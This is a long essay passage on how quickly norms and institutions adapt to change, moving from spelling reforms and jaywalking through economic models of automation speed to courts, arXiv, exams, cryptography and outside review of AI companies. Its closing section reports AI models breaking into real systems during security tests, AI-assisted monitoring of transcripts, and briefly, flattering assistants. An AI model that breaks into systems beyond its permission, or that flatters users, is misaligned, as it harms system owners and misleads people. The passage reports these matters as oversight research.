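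The hand-washing norm rose most in countries where people were most afraid of the disease. The strictness of government measures made no measurable difference. However, the respondents were mostly city people and often students, and every country had the virus, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The survey recorded what people thought others should do, not whether they washed their own hands.

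### Two centuries of spelling

Written language leaves a dated record of each change. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, tracked 2,541 changes of spelling and wording in digitised English and Spanish books published from 1800 to 2008. The Royal Spanish Academy ordered some of these changes, such as the one from *quando* to *cuando*. American dictionaries recommended others, such as *center* for *centre*, and nobody directed the rest.

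In their model, a share γ of writers follows the authority each year and the others copy current usage. Leaving out the few writers who never change, the share n using the new form a year later is

n(next year) = (1 − γ) · n + γ.

The remaining gap therefore shrinks by a fraction γ each year. For the Academy, γ was 0.2, so half of the gap closed in about three years. For the dictionaries, γ was 0.02, so closing half of it took about 34 years. Where nobody directed the change, γ was practically zero, and the new form spread only because a few writers always used it. One form of the Spanish past subjunctive took about two centuries to go from 20 to 80 percent of uses.

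These figures probably overstate the Academy's power. The study covers only 23 words, and on average the new spelling already had 42 percent of uses in the year of the reform, so the Academy was often endorsing a change that was well under way. The study also includes only changes that succeeded, and official reforms can fail. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt ordered the American government to use simplified spellings such as "thru", but he gave up within months, after Congress and the newspapers objected.

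### Telephones and streets

Telephone companies had more power over their customers than the Academy had over writers. According to Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023), AT&T asked users to pledge to be as courteous on the phone as they would be face to face. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that companies also cut off abusive callers and got laws passed that allowed customers to be fined or jailed for swearing.

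Telephone companies had less success discouraging chatting. Fischer told WNYC Studios in *Smooth Operator* that for about half a century companies printed notices in their directories telling people to be brief. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that one manager who surveyed calls in 1909 classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of seven and a half minutes. Both people on such a call wanted to talk, so neither had a reason to enforce the company's rule. The companies did most of the adjusting, and in the 1920s AT&T saw that sociable calls sold telephones and began to encourage them.

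Motorists were newcomers to city streets, but they won control of them. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) shows that in 1910 most Americans thought city streets belonged to everyone, including children at play, and blamed fast drivers for accidents. Cars killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

Rules for pedestrians failed at first. People ignored painted crosswalks, and some women in Kansas City hit policemen with their parasols. Judges often sided with pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions to require a device in every car that would cut the engine at 25 miles an hour. The car trade campaigned hard against the plan and voters rejected it, but the threat persuaded car clubs and dealers that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

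Advocates for cars used ridicule to get pedestrians out of the street. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. During safety weeks, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and in New York a clown let a slow Model T hit him repeatedly while the crowd laughed. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars. This norm took about twenty years to form, and Congress did not set safety standards for the cars themselves until 1966.

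Norton's evidence for the campaigns is strong, but he cannot measure how much they achieved. Many pedestrians had already left the roadway out of fear, so the campaigns may have done more to change who got the blame than to change where people walked. Either way, the norm that formed suited the better-organised side, as did the three defences that judges gave employers.

### What makes a norm quick

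| Norm | Can others see a breach? | Is the harm immediate? | Who pushed for it? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands in the pandemic | Sometimes | Yes | Health authorities, and people's own fear | Months |
| Spanish spelling reforms | Yes | No | An official academy | About 3 years to close half the gap |
| Keeping out of the roadway | Yes | Yes | Car clubs, against resistance | About 20 years |
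| American spelling | Yes | No | Dictionaries | About 34 years to close half the gap |
| Keeping telephone calls short | No | No | Telephone companies | Never formed |

Visible behaviour helps norms form because people can copy it and object to breaches. In *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 915 American adults answered repeated questions about masks over two years, and when they saw more people wearing masks, they became more likely to wear one. Immediate harm gives people a reason to care. A clear authority saves them from guessing which rule others will follow, but it can do little if those others do not want the rule.

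The comparison is rough because five cases are too few to separate three causes, and the last column mixes different measures. The street case shows that norms can form slowly despite visible deaths when two groups want opposite rules.

### Disclosure and classroom norms for AI

By these standards, a norm of disclosing AI use should form slowly, because readers usually cannot tell whether a colleague used a chatbot to write a report, and the report harms nobody if it is good. A journal can require authors to declare their use of AI, but it has to rely mostly on their honesty.

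In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use, so disclosure benefits only people who expect to be found out. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 percent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

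Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found a similar penalty in four experiments published in 2025. Participants judged people who used AI at work to be lazier and less competent. But among participants acting as managers, those who often used AI preferred candidates who used it too. If that preference holds outside the laboratory, the penalty should shrink as use spreads. People may then stop hiding their use without ever agreeing that they ought to disclose it.

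Students' use of AI, by contrast, has spread quickly. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed about 1,000 undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. The share who had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53 to 88 percent in a year. Eighty percent said their university's policy was clear. Only 18 percent reported putting AI-written text directly into their work, so many students seem to distinguish between asking AI for an explanation and handing in its answer. But students had an incentive to under-report handing in AI-written text.

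Universities have clear authority, but each sets its own rules and often leaves the details to teachers. A student may take one course that bans AI and another that requires it, and so learns to follow each teacher rather than a general norm. By the start of 2026, people had largely converged on using AI but not on when to admit it. All of this evidence dates from 2025, and much of it comes from volunteers judging invented cases.

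### Could AI slow norms down?

AI might also affect how fast people change their norms in general. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The simulation represents a person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, and the values that best fit current circumstances as another point that moves over time.

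At each step, a person's values shift slightly at random, towards those of friends, and towards the values that fit. They also shift towards the assistant's record of what the person used to value. The assistant updates that record, but with a delay. In the simplest version, with one person and steady change, the person ends up behind by

lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λ · w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates its record, and w the speed at which the person learns from circumstances. With the paper's standard values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag is 20 steps. If the assistant updated five times as fast, it would be 24.

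After a sudden large change, simulated people with weak assistants recovered quickly, while those with strong assistants stayed far from the values that fitted the new conditions. People with strong assistants also kept using them, because person and assistant still agreed with each other. In another version, institutions follow public opinion, so they also change more slowly when people do. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions follow opinion at the same speed as people learn, the standard assistant cuts the pace of change from a half to a third of what outside conditions alone would produce.

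These results follow from the model's assumptions that everyone has an assistant, that all the assistants behave alike, and that each one pulls its user towards the past. The researchers chose the strength of that pull and did not estimate it from data. The model's time steps do not correspond to a set number of years. The model also assumes that people should adapt to every change in circumstances, though the researchers acknowledge that an attachment to old values could protect people against a harmful change, such as the loss of human rights.

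The assumption about the direction of the pull matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. An assistant that flatters its users would instead reinforce what they already believe. Tomašev and colleagues also cite evidence that flattery is common among current models.

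The model also keeps the same people throughout, although in the labour-market studies young entrants did much of the adjusting. A teenager's first assistant has no record of the user's old values to pull them back towards. It would learn the teenager's values while they are still forming, and nobody has yet measured whether the teenager or the assistant has more influence on the other.

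## Economic models of the best speed of adoption

Tomašev and colleagues took the speed of outside change as given and asked how far people fell behind. Economists have also asked how fast a government should let a useful change arrive if people adjust slowly.

The argument grew out of trade policy. When a country cuts its tariffs, it usually becomes richer, but people who built their careers in a protected industry lose. In 1984 the economist Michael Mussa argued that a government could justify gradual cuts by "a desire to limit the income and wealth losses" in those industries (quoted by Lehr and Restrepo). He saw this as a matter of fairness. His analysis of efficiency alone supported cutting the highest tariffs most aggressively.

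### A temporary tax on machines

Lehr and Restrepo built a model that covers machines as well as imports. Workers live on separate "islands", each representing a kind of job, and at first they all earn the same wage. Then a technology that can do the work arrives on some islands. As its cost falls over time, wages there fall too, because employers will not pay a worker more than the machine costs. Wages on the other islands rise. Each year a constant share α of the workers on a disrupted island moves to another one, so half of them have left after about 0.69 / α years (the half-life).

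The two economists inferred α from how much income the affected workers lost.

| Disruption | Share leaving each year | Half-life | Half-life including retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs in the US after 1985 | 2.7% | 26 years | 15 years |
| US jobs facing Chinese imports after 1991 | 1.8% | 39 years | 18 years |
| Protected industries in Colombia after 1990 | 3% | 23 years | 14 years |

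The last column measures how fast a disrupted occupation empties. It adds 2 percent a year for older workers who retire while young ones start in other jobs. Someone already working in the occupation faces the longer half-life, calculated without that 2 percent.

The best tax on the machines depends on how many people it would still help. In the simplest case, with one disrupted occupation, it is roughly

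tax = (W / M) · g · e.

W is the total wages still paid in the occupation, M is spending on the machines, and g is how much more a dollar is worth to a disrupted worker than to the average person. The term e is the percentage by which wages in the occupation fall when use of the machines rises by 1 percent. The best tax is 8 percent if W is twice M and g and e are both 0.2. It falls to 2 percent once half the workers have left and spending on machines has doubled, and to zero when everyone has left.

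Lehr and Restrepo calculated that the best tax on automating routine jobs was 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 on the quickest schedule. Without the tax, automation made workers in disrupted jobs worse off by the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their consumption and made everyone else 8 percent better off. The tax would have turned those workers' loss into a small gain and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 or 2 percentage points. A similar tax on Chinese imports would have helped less, and the affected workers would still have lost the equivalent of up to 9 percent of their consumption.

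If workers can save, the best policy in the model holds automation back completely for the first four or five years. This gives workers time to save and move before their wages fall. The effect is the same as announcing a technology several years before its release.

A government that could identify displaced workers and pay them directly would have no reason to tax machines. But identifying them is hard. American payments to workers hurt by trade rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings lost to Chinese competition. A tax on machines also makes staying in a declining job more attractive, so the government should phase it out sooner if workers respond strongly to that incentive.

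### Why a tax is different from slower progress

Lehr and Restrepo found that progress at half the speed would have reduced overall welfare by 0.42 percent in the case of routine jobs and 0.05 percent in the case of Chinese imports, even with no tax in place.

Suppose 100 firms each rent a machine, and two of them save less than $1 by doing so, 50 cents each on average. If the government adds a tax of $1, those two firms go back to using workers, and society loses $1 in savings. The other 98 firms pay $98 in tax, which the government can return to the public. Now suppose there is no tax, but the machine costs $1 more to make because the technology is less advanced. The same two firms give it up, and the other 98 spend an extra $98 on real resources that nobody gets back. The loss is $99 instead of $1. Wages benefit equally in both cases because the price of the machine rises by the same amount.

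A large tax loses this advantage. If firms' savings are evenly spread, raising the tax from $1 to $2 deters four firms instead of two, and their average lost saving is $1 instead of 50 cents, so the total loss quadruples. This is why the best tax in the model is modest. The model also implies that once this tax is in place, faster invention always helps, because the government can use the tax to control how fast firms adopt new technology.

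### Colombia's fast reform

In 1990, effective tariffs on manufactured imports into Colombia were about 75 percent. By 1992 the government had cut them to about 25 percent in most industries. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best policy would have kept a quarter of the extra protection until 2000. The government's actual pace would have been best only if workers had left the affected industries at a rate of 20 percent a year, with half of them gone in about three and a half years.

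The Colombian government had planned a gradual reform, but sped it up because it feared that firms would not believe in a slow one and that opponents might stop it halfway. The model leaves out these risks because it assumes that the government keeps to its schedule. A slower reform would have reduced the affected workers' losses by only 1 or 2 percentage points, out of 10 to 12. A government that doubted it could finish a ten-year reform might reasonably have accepted the larger losses.

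### Workers who cannot borrow

Under Mussa's argument, the winners should give up something for the losers. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, reached the stronger conclusion that firms automate too fast even by the standards of a planner who does not care about equality.

The reason is that displaced workers have little money when they need it most. A clerk who loses her job may expect to earn well again after retraining and would like to borrow against that income, but banks will not lend to her. Suppose she can spend $70 a day now and $100 a day in five years. With the preferences the model assumes, including a good deal of impatience, an extra dollar now is worth more than three times as much to her as an extra dollar in five years. To shareholders who can borrow and save at 4 percent, an extra dollar now is worth only about $1.22 five years from now.

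Automation costs money early and pays off late, because output rises fully only after workers have moved to other jobs. A project that costs $1 today and returns $1.50 in five years is therefore good for shareholders but bad for a displaced clerk who needs money sooner. Firms consider only the shareholders' view. They also ignore how their combined decisions lower wages during the years when displaced workers are short of cash.

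In the quantitative version of the model, automation left to the market gets halfway to its final level in 20 years. A planner indifferent to equality would slow this to about 47 years, for a gain worth 3.8 percent of consumption. For a planner who also values equality, the gain is 5.9 percent. In the revised version that Beraja and Zorzi published in 2025, the best speed is still considerably lower than the market's.

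The size of this gain depends heavily on how much people have saved. When the economists nearly doubled liquid savings in the economy, the gain fell from 3.8 to 0.6 percent. They also ruled out borrowing, which probably makes workers look more financially constrained than they are. However, giving each affected worker $10,000 at the start produced a gain of only 0.3 percent, because a single early payment does little for people who run short of money years later.

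In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government should tax investment that displaces workers and subsidise investment that makes everyone more productive. They do not recommend less investment overall. With AI, the two kinds of investment may be hard to distinguish, because the same software can help one firm's staff and replace another's.

### A queue for retraining

Both models assume that a worker's chance of moving does not depend on how many others are trying to move. Lehr and Restrepo mention crowded retraining as another reason for gradualism but leave it out of their model. Levy Yeyati's model centres on this crowding, with displaced workers queuing for retraining and some giving up for good.

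If a share s of all jobs will eventually be automated, and adoption follows the logistic curve with speed κ, the number of people displaced each year is

s · κ · a · (1 − a),

where a is the fraction of the automation already done. The product a(1 − a) is largest at the halfway point, when it equals one quarter. Peak displacement is therefore s · κ / 4.

If the workforce is 100 million and the share is 0.3, 30 million people eventually lose their jobs. At a speed of 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and 1.5 million people (1.5 percent of the workforce) lose their jobs in the worst year. At a speed of 0.8, adoption takes 5.5 years, and 6 million people (6 percent) lose their jobs in the worst year.

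Now suppose the country can retrain 2 million people a year. On the slow path, a queue never forms. On the fast path, new arrivals exceed retraining places for almost six years, and the queue grows to about 13 million people. Clearing it takes about eight more years, if everyone is willing to wait.

Faster adoption also brings the extra output sooner. But that benefit levels off because the final amount of automation is fixed, while the losses from unemployment and permanent exit keep rising with speed. Levy Yeyati therefore finds that an intermediate speed is best, and that firms exceed it because none of them bears the losses from lengthening the queue. In his illustration, the best speed is 0.36, at which adoption takes about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The market's speed is 0.90, at which it takes about 5.

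More retraining capacity raises the best speed of automation, so training and speed limits can work together. Training places do the most good if they exist before the peak, which is when workers are most likely to give up. Firms can help by retraining their own staff. If they retrained half the people they displaced, the fast path's peak in the example would fall from 6 million to 3 million.

The illustration exaggerates the gap between the best speed and the actual one. Levy Yeyati did not estimate the market speed of 0.90, and his own range from surveys of AI adoption is 0.3 to 0.6. Census figures on American firms imply about 0.5. These speeds run from slightly below his best speed to well above it, though the surveys measure how many firms have the technology, not how many jobs it has replaced. He also acknowledges that his simplified wage equation ignores how automation raises demand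 for other workers, which overstates the case for slowing down.

Levy Yeyati's simulations compare a slow adoption path (speed 0.15) with a fast one (speed 1). At the end, 93 percent of working-age people are still in the labour force on the slow path and 85 percent on the fast path. After about 33 years, wages in the surviving jobs on the fast path overtake those on the slow path, because so many people have stopped competing for those jobs. A government that judged the transition by wages alone would then prefer the fast path, even though it had pushed more people out of work.

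### What these models leave out

The first assumption to test is that automation has a fixed end point. Levy Yeyati fixes the share of jobs that will eventually be automated, and Lehr and Restrepo fix how good the technology eventually becomes. If firms improve AI by using it, slower adoption will leave everyone with worse AI later, and the best speed is higher than the models estimate. But if AI keeps learning to do more jobs, the models are too optimistic about retraining, because they assume that a worker who leaves a disrupted job is safe in the next one. A translator who retrains as a bookkeeper might have to change jobs again within a few years, so slower adoption would give her more time but not a lasting job.

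New kinds of work could solve that problem. Levy Yeyati adds them in an extension of his model and finds that the faster they appear, the faster a country can automate without harm. But if there are too few, wages still fall even if all of them appear at once.

The models include the output that a delay postpones, but they leave out benefits that people lose for good. If an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year by finding cancers earlier, delaying it by five years would mean 5,000 more deaths. A tax limited to software that replaces workers would avoid some of this loss, but not all of it, because a system that reads scans may both save patients and replace radiologists.

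None of the three models includes a rival country that automates faster. If one country taxes automation and its neighbours do not, firms abroad can undersell its producers, and its workers may lose their jobs to imports instead of machines. By the estimates above, that would be worse for them, since people left jobs exposed to imports even more slowly than they left routine jobs. The government could tax the imports too, but this is harder for services delivered over the internet.

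The recommended tax rates may also be far too low for AI. In the calibration for routine jobs, machines cut costs by about 30 percent over two decades, so a 10 percent tax offset a large part of the saving. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves every year, a 10 percent tax delays the price drop by less than two months. Lehr and Restrepo found that the best tax was higher where the technology advanced faster, which suggests that the right tax on AI could be much larger than 10 percent, though the historical estimates can't be used to work out the rate.

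### How an AI company should set its prices

The case for a tax also assumes that competition keeps the price of the technology close to its cost. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, drop that assumption and ask how an AI company with a social mission should price its product. Their starting point is the standard rule for a monopolist,

(P − C) / P = m / ε,

where P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A company that wants only profit has m equal to 1. Wanting more people to have access lowers m, and wanting to protect workers' wages raises it, mostly in the early years before workers have moved.

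If the cost is $50 and ε is 3, the profit-seeking price is $75. The price is $60 if m is 0.5 and about $83 if m is 1.2.

The two economists applied the rule to 525 American occupations. They assumed that in each occupation one company had an AI system that could do the job at half the cost of a worker, and that 4 percent of workers leave a disrupted occupation each year.

| Who sets the price | Markup over cost at launch | Markup in the long run |
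|---|---|---|
| A company that wants only profit | 32% | 50% |
| A company that also values access | 15% | 20% |
| A company that also values fairness and stable wages | 33% where AI replaces the lowest-paid, 15% where it replaces the highest-paid | 20% |
| A government planner that values fairness and stable wages | 7% for the lowest-paid, under 1% for the highest-paid | 0% |

A monopolist therefore charges more than the planner would, which already slows adoption more than the planner wants. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that taxing AI as well would hurt customers and protect workers only a little. They advise a socially minded monopolist to price close to cost, except perhaps in the first few years.

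That advice depends on the level of competition. If three identical companies sell the same AI, the profit term in the formula shrinks to a third, prices fall towards cost, and protecting workers again becomes a reason to charge more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products, so the market is far from a monopoly, and the earlier case for a temporary tax still partly holds. The paper also leaves out catastrophic risks. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

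A profit-seeking company would raise its markup over time, from 32 to 50 percent in the table, because fewer workers remain to compete with its product. A gradual transition needs the opposite, with high prices first and low prices later. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a "double harm" of this kind, in which displaced workers may lose real wages when AI is cheap and lose again when its price rises. The paper's model suggests that regulating AI companies' fees while helping displaced workers find jobs can raise national welfare.

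### Risks that nobody knows yet

These models all assume that everyone knows what the technology will do. Lehr and Restrepo place Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) among studies of social risks that people can learn about over time or by testing. The chance to learn about such risks can justify delaying adoption even if every displaced worker finds a new job immediately.

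Suppose a technology will bring a country benefits of $10 billion a year for 20 years, but has a one in ten chance of doing permanent damage worth $1,000 billion. Adopting it now is worth $200 billion minus an expected loss of $100 billion, or $100 billion. If a two-year trial would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is better. There is a nine in ten chance that the trial finds no danger and the country collects $180 billion over the remaining 18 years. Otherwise, the country abandons the technology and loses nothing, so waiting is worth $162 billion on average.

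The result reverses if the danger appears only after millions of people have used the technology for years. The trial then finds nothing whether or not the technology is dangerous, so the country adopts it two years late with the same risk, and the expected value falls to $80 billion. Spreading adoption over several years helps here only if early use reveals the harm while it is still small enough to stop.

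## Where AI is already outrunning institutions

The retraining queue in Levy Yeyati's model is a projection, but AI has already lengthened some real queues. A chatbot can draft a lawsuit, a research paper or an essay in minutes, while the clerk, referee or teacher who receives it often reads no faster than before. Governments have to replace much of the world's encryption sooner than they planned, partly because of AI discoveries. The few outside groups that check AI companies have to keep up with models that change every few months.

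### Lawsuits without lawyers

Anyone can sue in an American federal court without a lawyer (suing "pro se"). The complaint, the document that opens a case, is hard for a layperson to write, and chatbots have made it much easier. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT came out, 11.3 percent of plaintiffs had no lawyer, and that share was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards the share averaged 16.9 percent and rose by 3 points a year, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the data.

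People without lawyers filed about 6,400 cases a quarter, up from 4,150, but the total rose only 3 percent, from about 36,700 to 37,800, because lawyers filed slightly fewer. The rise in the total leaves out most of the new load on courts, because cases filed without a lawyer can take more time. A clerk or judge may have to work out a claim that a lawyer would have set out clearly.

To estimate how many plaintiffs had used AI, Cohen-Sasson analysed the text of 12,842 complaints in two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. AI-written prose tends to have sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and certain words that chatbots overuse. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on these three traits and flagged it if its average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote this way before chatbots existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that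 exceeded the same threshold. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 for those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for pasted text. The method would miss plaintiffs who only asked a chatbot for advice.

All three traits appeared together in 8.3 percent of the later complaints and 2.1 percent of the earlier ones, which suggests that the method works. This is better evidence than the flagged share rising in step with the number of ChatGPT users, since any two steadily rising quantities will do that.

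Flagged complaints cited more law than the others, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but they did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. Too few cases reached a judgment to show a difference in how often plaintiffs won. Chatbots may supply legal language when judges are looking for specific facts. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user can make a weak claim look strong. The study cannot separate these explanations or prove that AI caused the rise in filings.

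About four in five flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before. If the share who win stays about the same, the extra filings will mean that more people win. Partly for this reason, and partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, Cohen-Sasson opposes banning litigants from using AI and recommends staff training and better sorting of cases instead.

More judges would help too, but Congress rarely adds federal judgeships. It passed a broad increase in 1990 and did not pass another until December 2024, when President Biden vetoed the bill. Courts could use AI to sort filings, but procurement rules, ethics standards and doubts about reliability make them slower to adopt it than the people who sue.

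### More research papers than reviewers can read

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free server, often before any journal has reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then again in two. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, who are mostly volunteers.

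arXiv had already tried deterrence. In May, Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reported doubts that it could check enough papers to enforce its new penalties. On 1 October it limited each person to submitting two papers a month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation.

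Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large groups could get around the cap by taking turns to submit, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors. But the record does not necessarily mean the cap failed, because October is usually a busy month. Submissions rose by 4 percent between September and October this year, compared with about a sixth in 2024. The cap may have prevented some of the usual increase, though one month is too little to tell.

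The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have. Someone who uses AI well may honestly finish a good paper every week. A real drawback of arXiv's cap on submissions is that it treats that person like someone who posts junk. arXiv counts papers because counting is quick and its volunteers don't have time to judge them.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, also had a surge in submissions. It had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. In November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665. If each paper were read by three members of the 99-person committee, each member would have to read about 50 papers, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions.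 Outside reviewers do part of this work, but other conferences need them too. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

STOC's new rules go further than arXiv's cap. No author may appear on more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, papers without a video count as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video is easy to make for someone who understands the paper and hard for someone who generated five papers without understanding them. Reviewers don't have to watch it, so it adds less to their work than to the authors'. The cap doesn't restrict how many authors submit, though, and the list of submissions was still twice as long as in earlier years. STOC will announce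 its decisions in February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the committee could read the papers properly.

Reviewers may use AI with the authors' consent, and STOC is exploring private tools for them. A computer can also check a proof line by line if the authors write it in a suitable language. This saves a lot of checking but doesn't determine whether the result matters.

### Essays and exams

A student essay used to show a teacher what the student knew and that the student had done the work. Undergraduates adopted AI faster than universities could replace the essay. By early 2025, most of the British undergraduates in the Higher Education Policy Institute's survey were using AI for assessed work.

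Exam markers seldom notice answers written by AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4 for 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. Markers did not flag 94 percent of these answers. On average, the AI answers scored about half a grade higher than those of real students. The exams were online and unsupervised, and GPT-4 was far weaker than the models students use now.

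Universities can return to supervised exams fairly quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exams, had risen by 80 percent in two years at Berkeley's campus store. But a two-hour handwritten exam cannot test whether someone can research and write a long argument. An oral exam can test whether a student understands a long essay, but a lecturer who questions each of 200 students for 15 minutes needs 50 hours, more than a working week, for one assignment.

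AI could conduct some oral exams. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University reported in late 2025 that a voice agent had examined 36 of his students for about $15 in total. If this also works with larger classes, universities could add oral exams without hiring many more examiners. Schools have a harder problem, because younger pupils still have more basic skills to learn and teachers deal with homework every day. Fixing university exams next year also won't help students who have already graduated without learning to write.

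### Replacing the world's encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and a computer prove its identity. Banking, messaging and software updates depend on it. Public-key cryptography relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but that a large quantum computer could. The American standards agency NIST therefore began choosing replacements in 2016. In 2024 it published the first standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

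At the end of November 2026, AI research raised questions about both current and quantum-resistant cryptography. Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two quantum-resistant methods, but do not break either in practice (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). AI developers had also privately disclosed discoveries that affect the cryptography in use today (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly, and the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, also called for urgent action.

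| Who has to switch | Target date |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030 (previously 2035) |
| British organisations, for their highest-priority systems | 1 January 2031 |

The British date comes from KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* and the others from Otto. Earlier in 2026, before the latest discoveries, a presidential order brought the federal deadline forward by five years, but Britain has not moved its date.

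The parts of the internet that a few companies control have moved fastest. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it carried used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. Browser makers and large hosts had switched by updating their software, and most users noticed nothing. The figure does not cover the signatures that websites use to prove their identity, which were still mostly the older kind.

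Many organisations do not know how much they have to replace. The US National Security Agency's December advisory tells them to inventory the public-key methods they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. AI can help programmers find and rewrite old code, but someone has to physically replace that equipment, such as a controller in a pumping station, and devices bought this year may stay in service for a decade or more.

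A company that hurries to install ML-KEM could have to replace it if the attacks improve. The agency therefore gives as much priority to making cryptography easy to replace as to making it strong. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep a technology flexible, and it should shorten the next switch as well as this one. Waiting is also risky, because anyone who copies encrypted messages today can store them and read them once there is a way to break the encryption, and upgrading later will not protect those messages.

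### Checking the AI companies

Outside evaluators have less to work with than any of these institutions. METR, an American nonprofit, tests leading AI models and reviews companies' claims about their safety. In May 2026 it published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report dated February (METR, 2026). Anthropic published another report in August. METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

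The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. If they are right, a claim of low risk could stop being true as soon as the models improve, even if nobody changes the safeguards.

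METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. At the fast end of the UN panel's estimate, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles in about that time.

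Evaluators' access has improved quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team much the same access as employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

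AI models produce more text than a small team can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which the company's own model, Claude, then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, six people working full time would have needed about 64 years to read them. AI is the only practical way to check so much, but a reviewer with the same flaws as the model under review may overlook the same things.

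Outside checking still helped. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic staff found transcripts that the company's earlier, smaller search had missed. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

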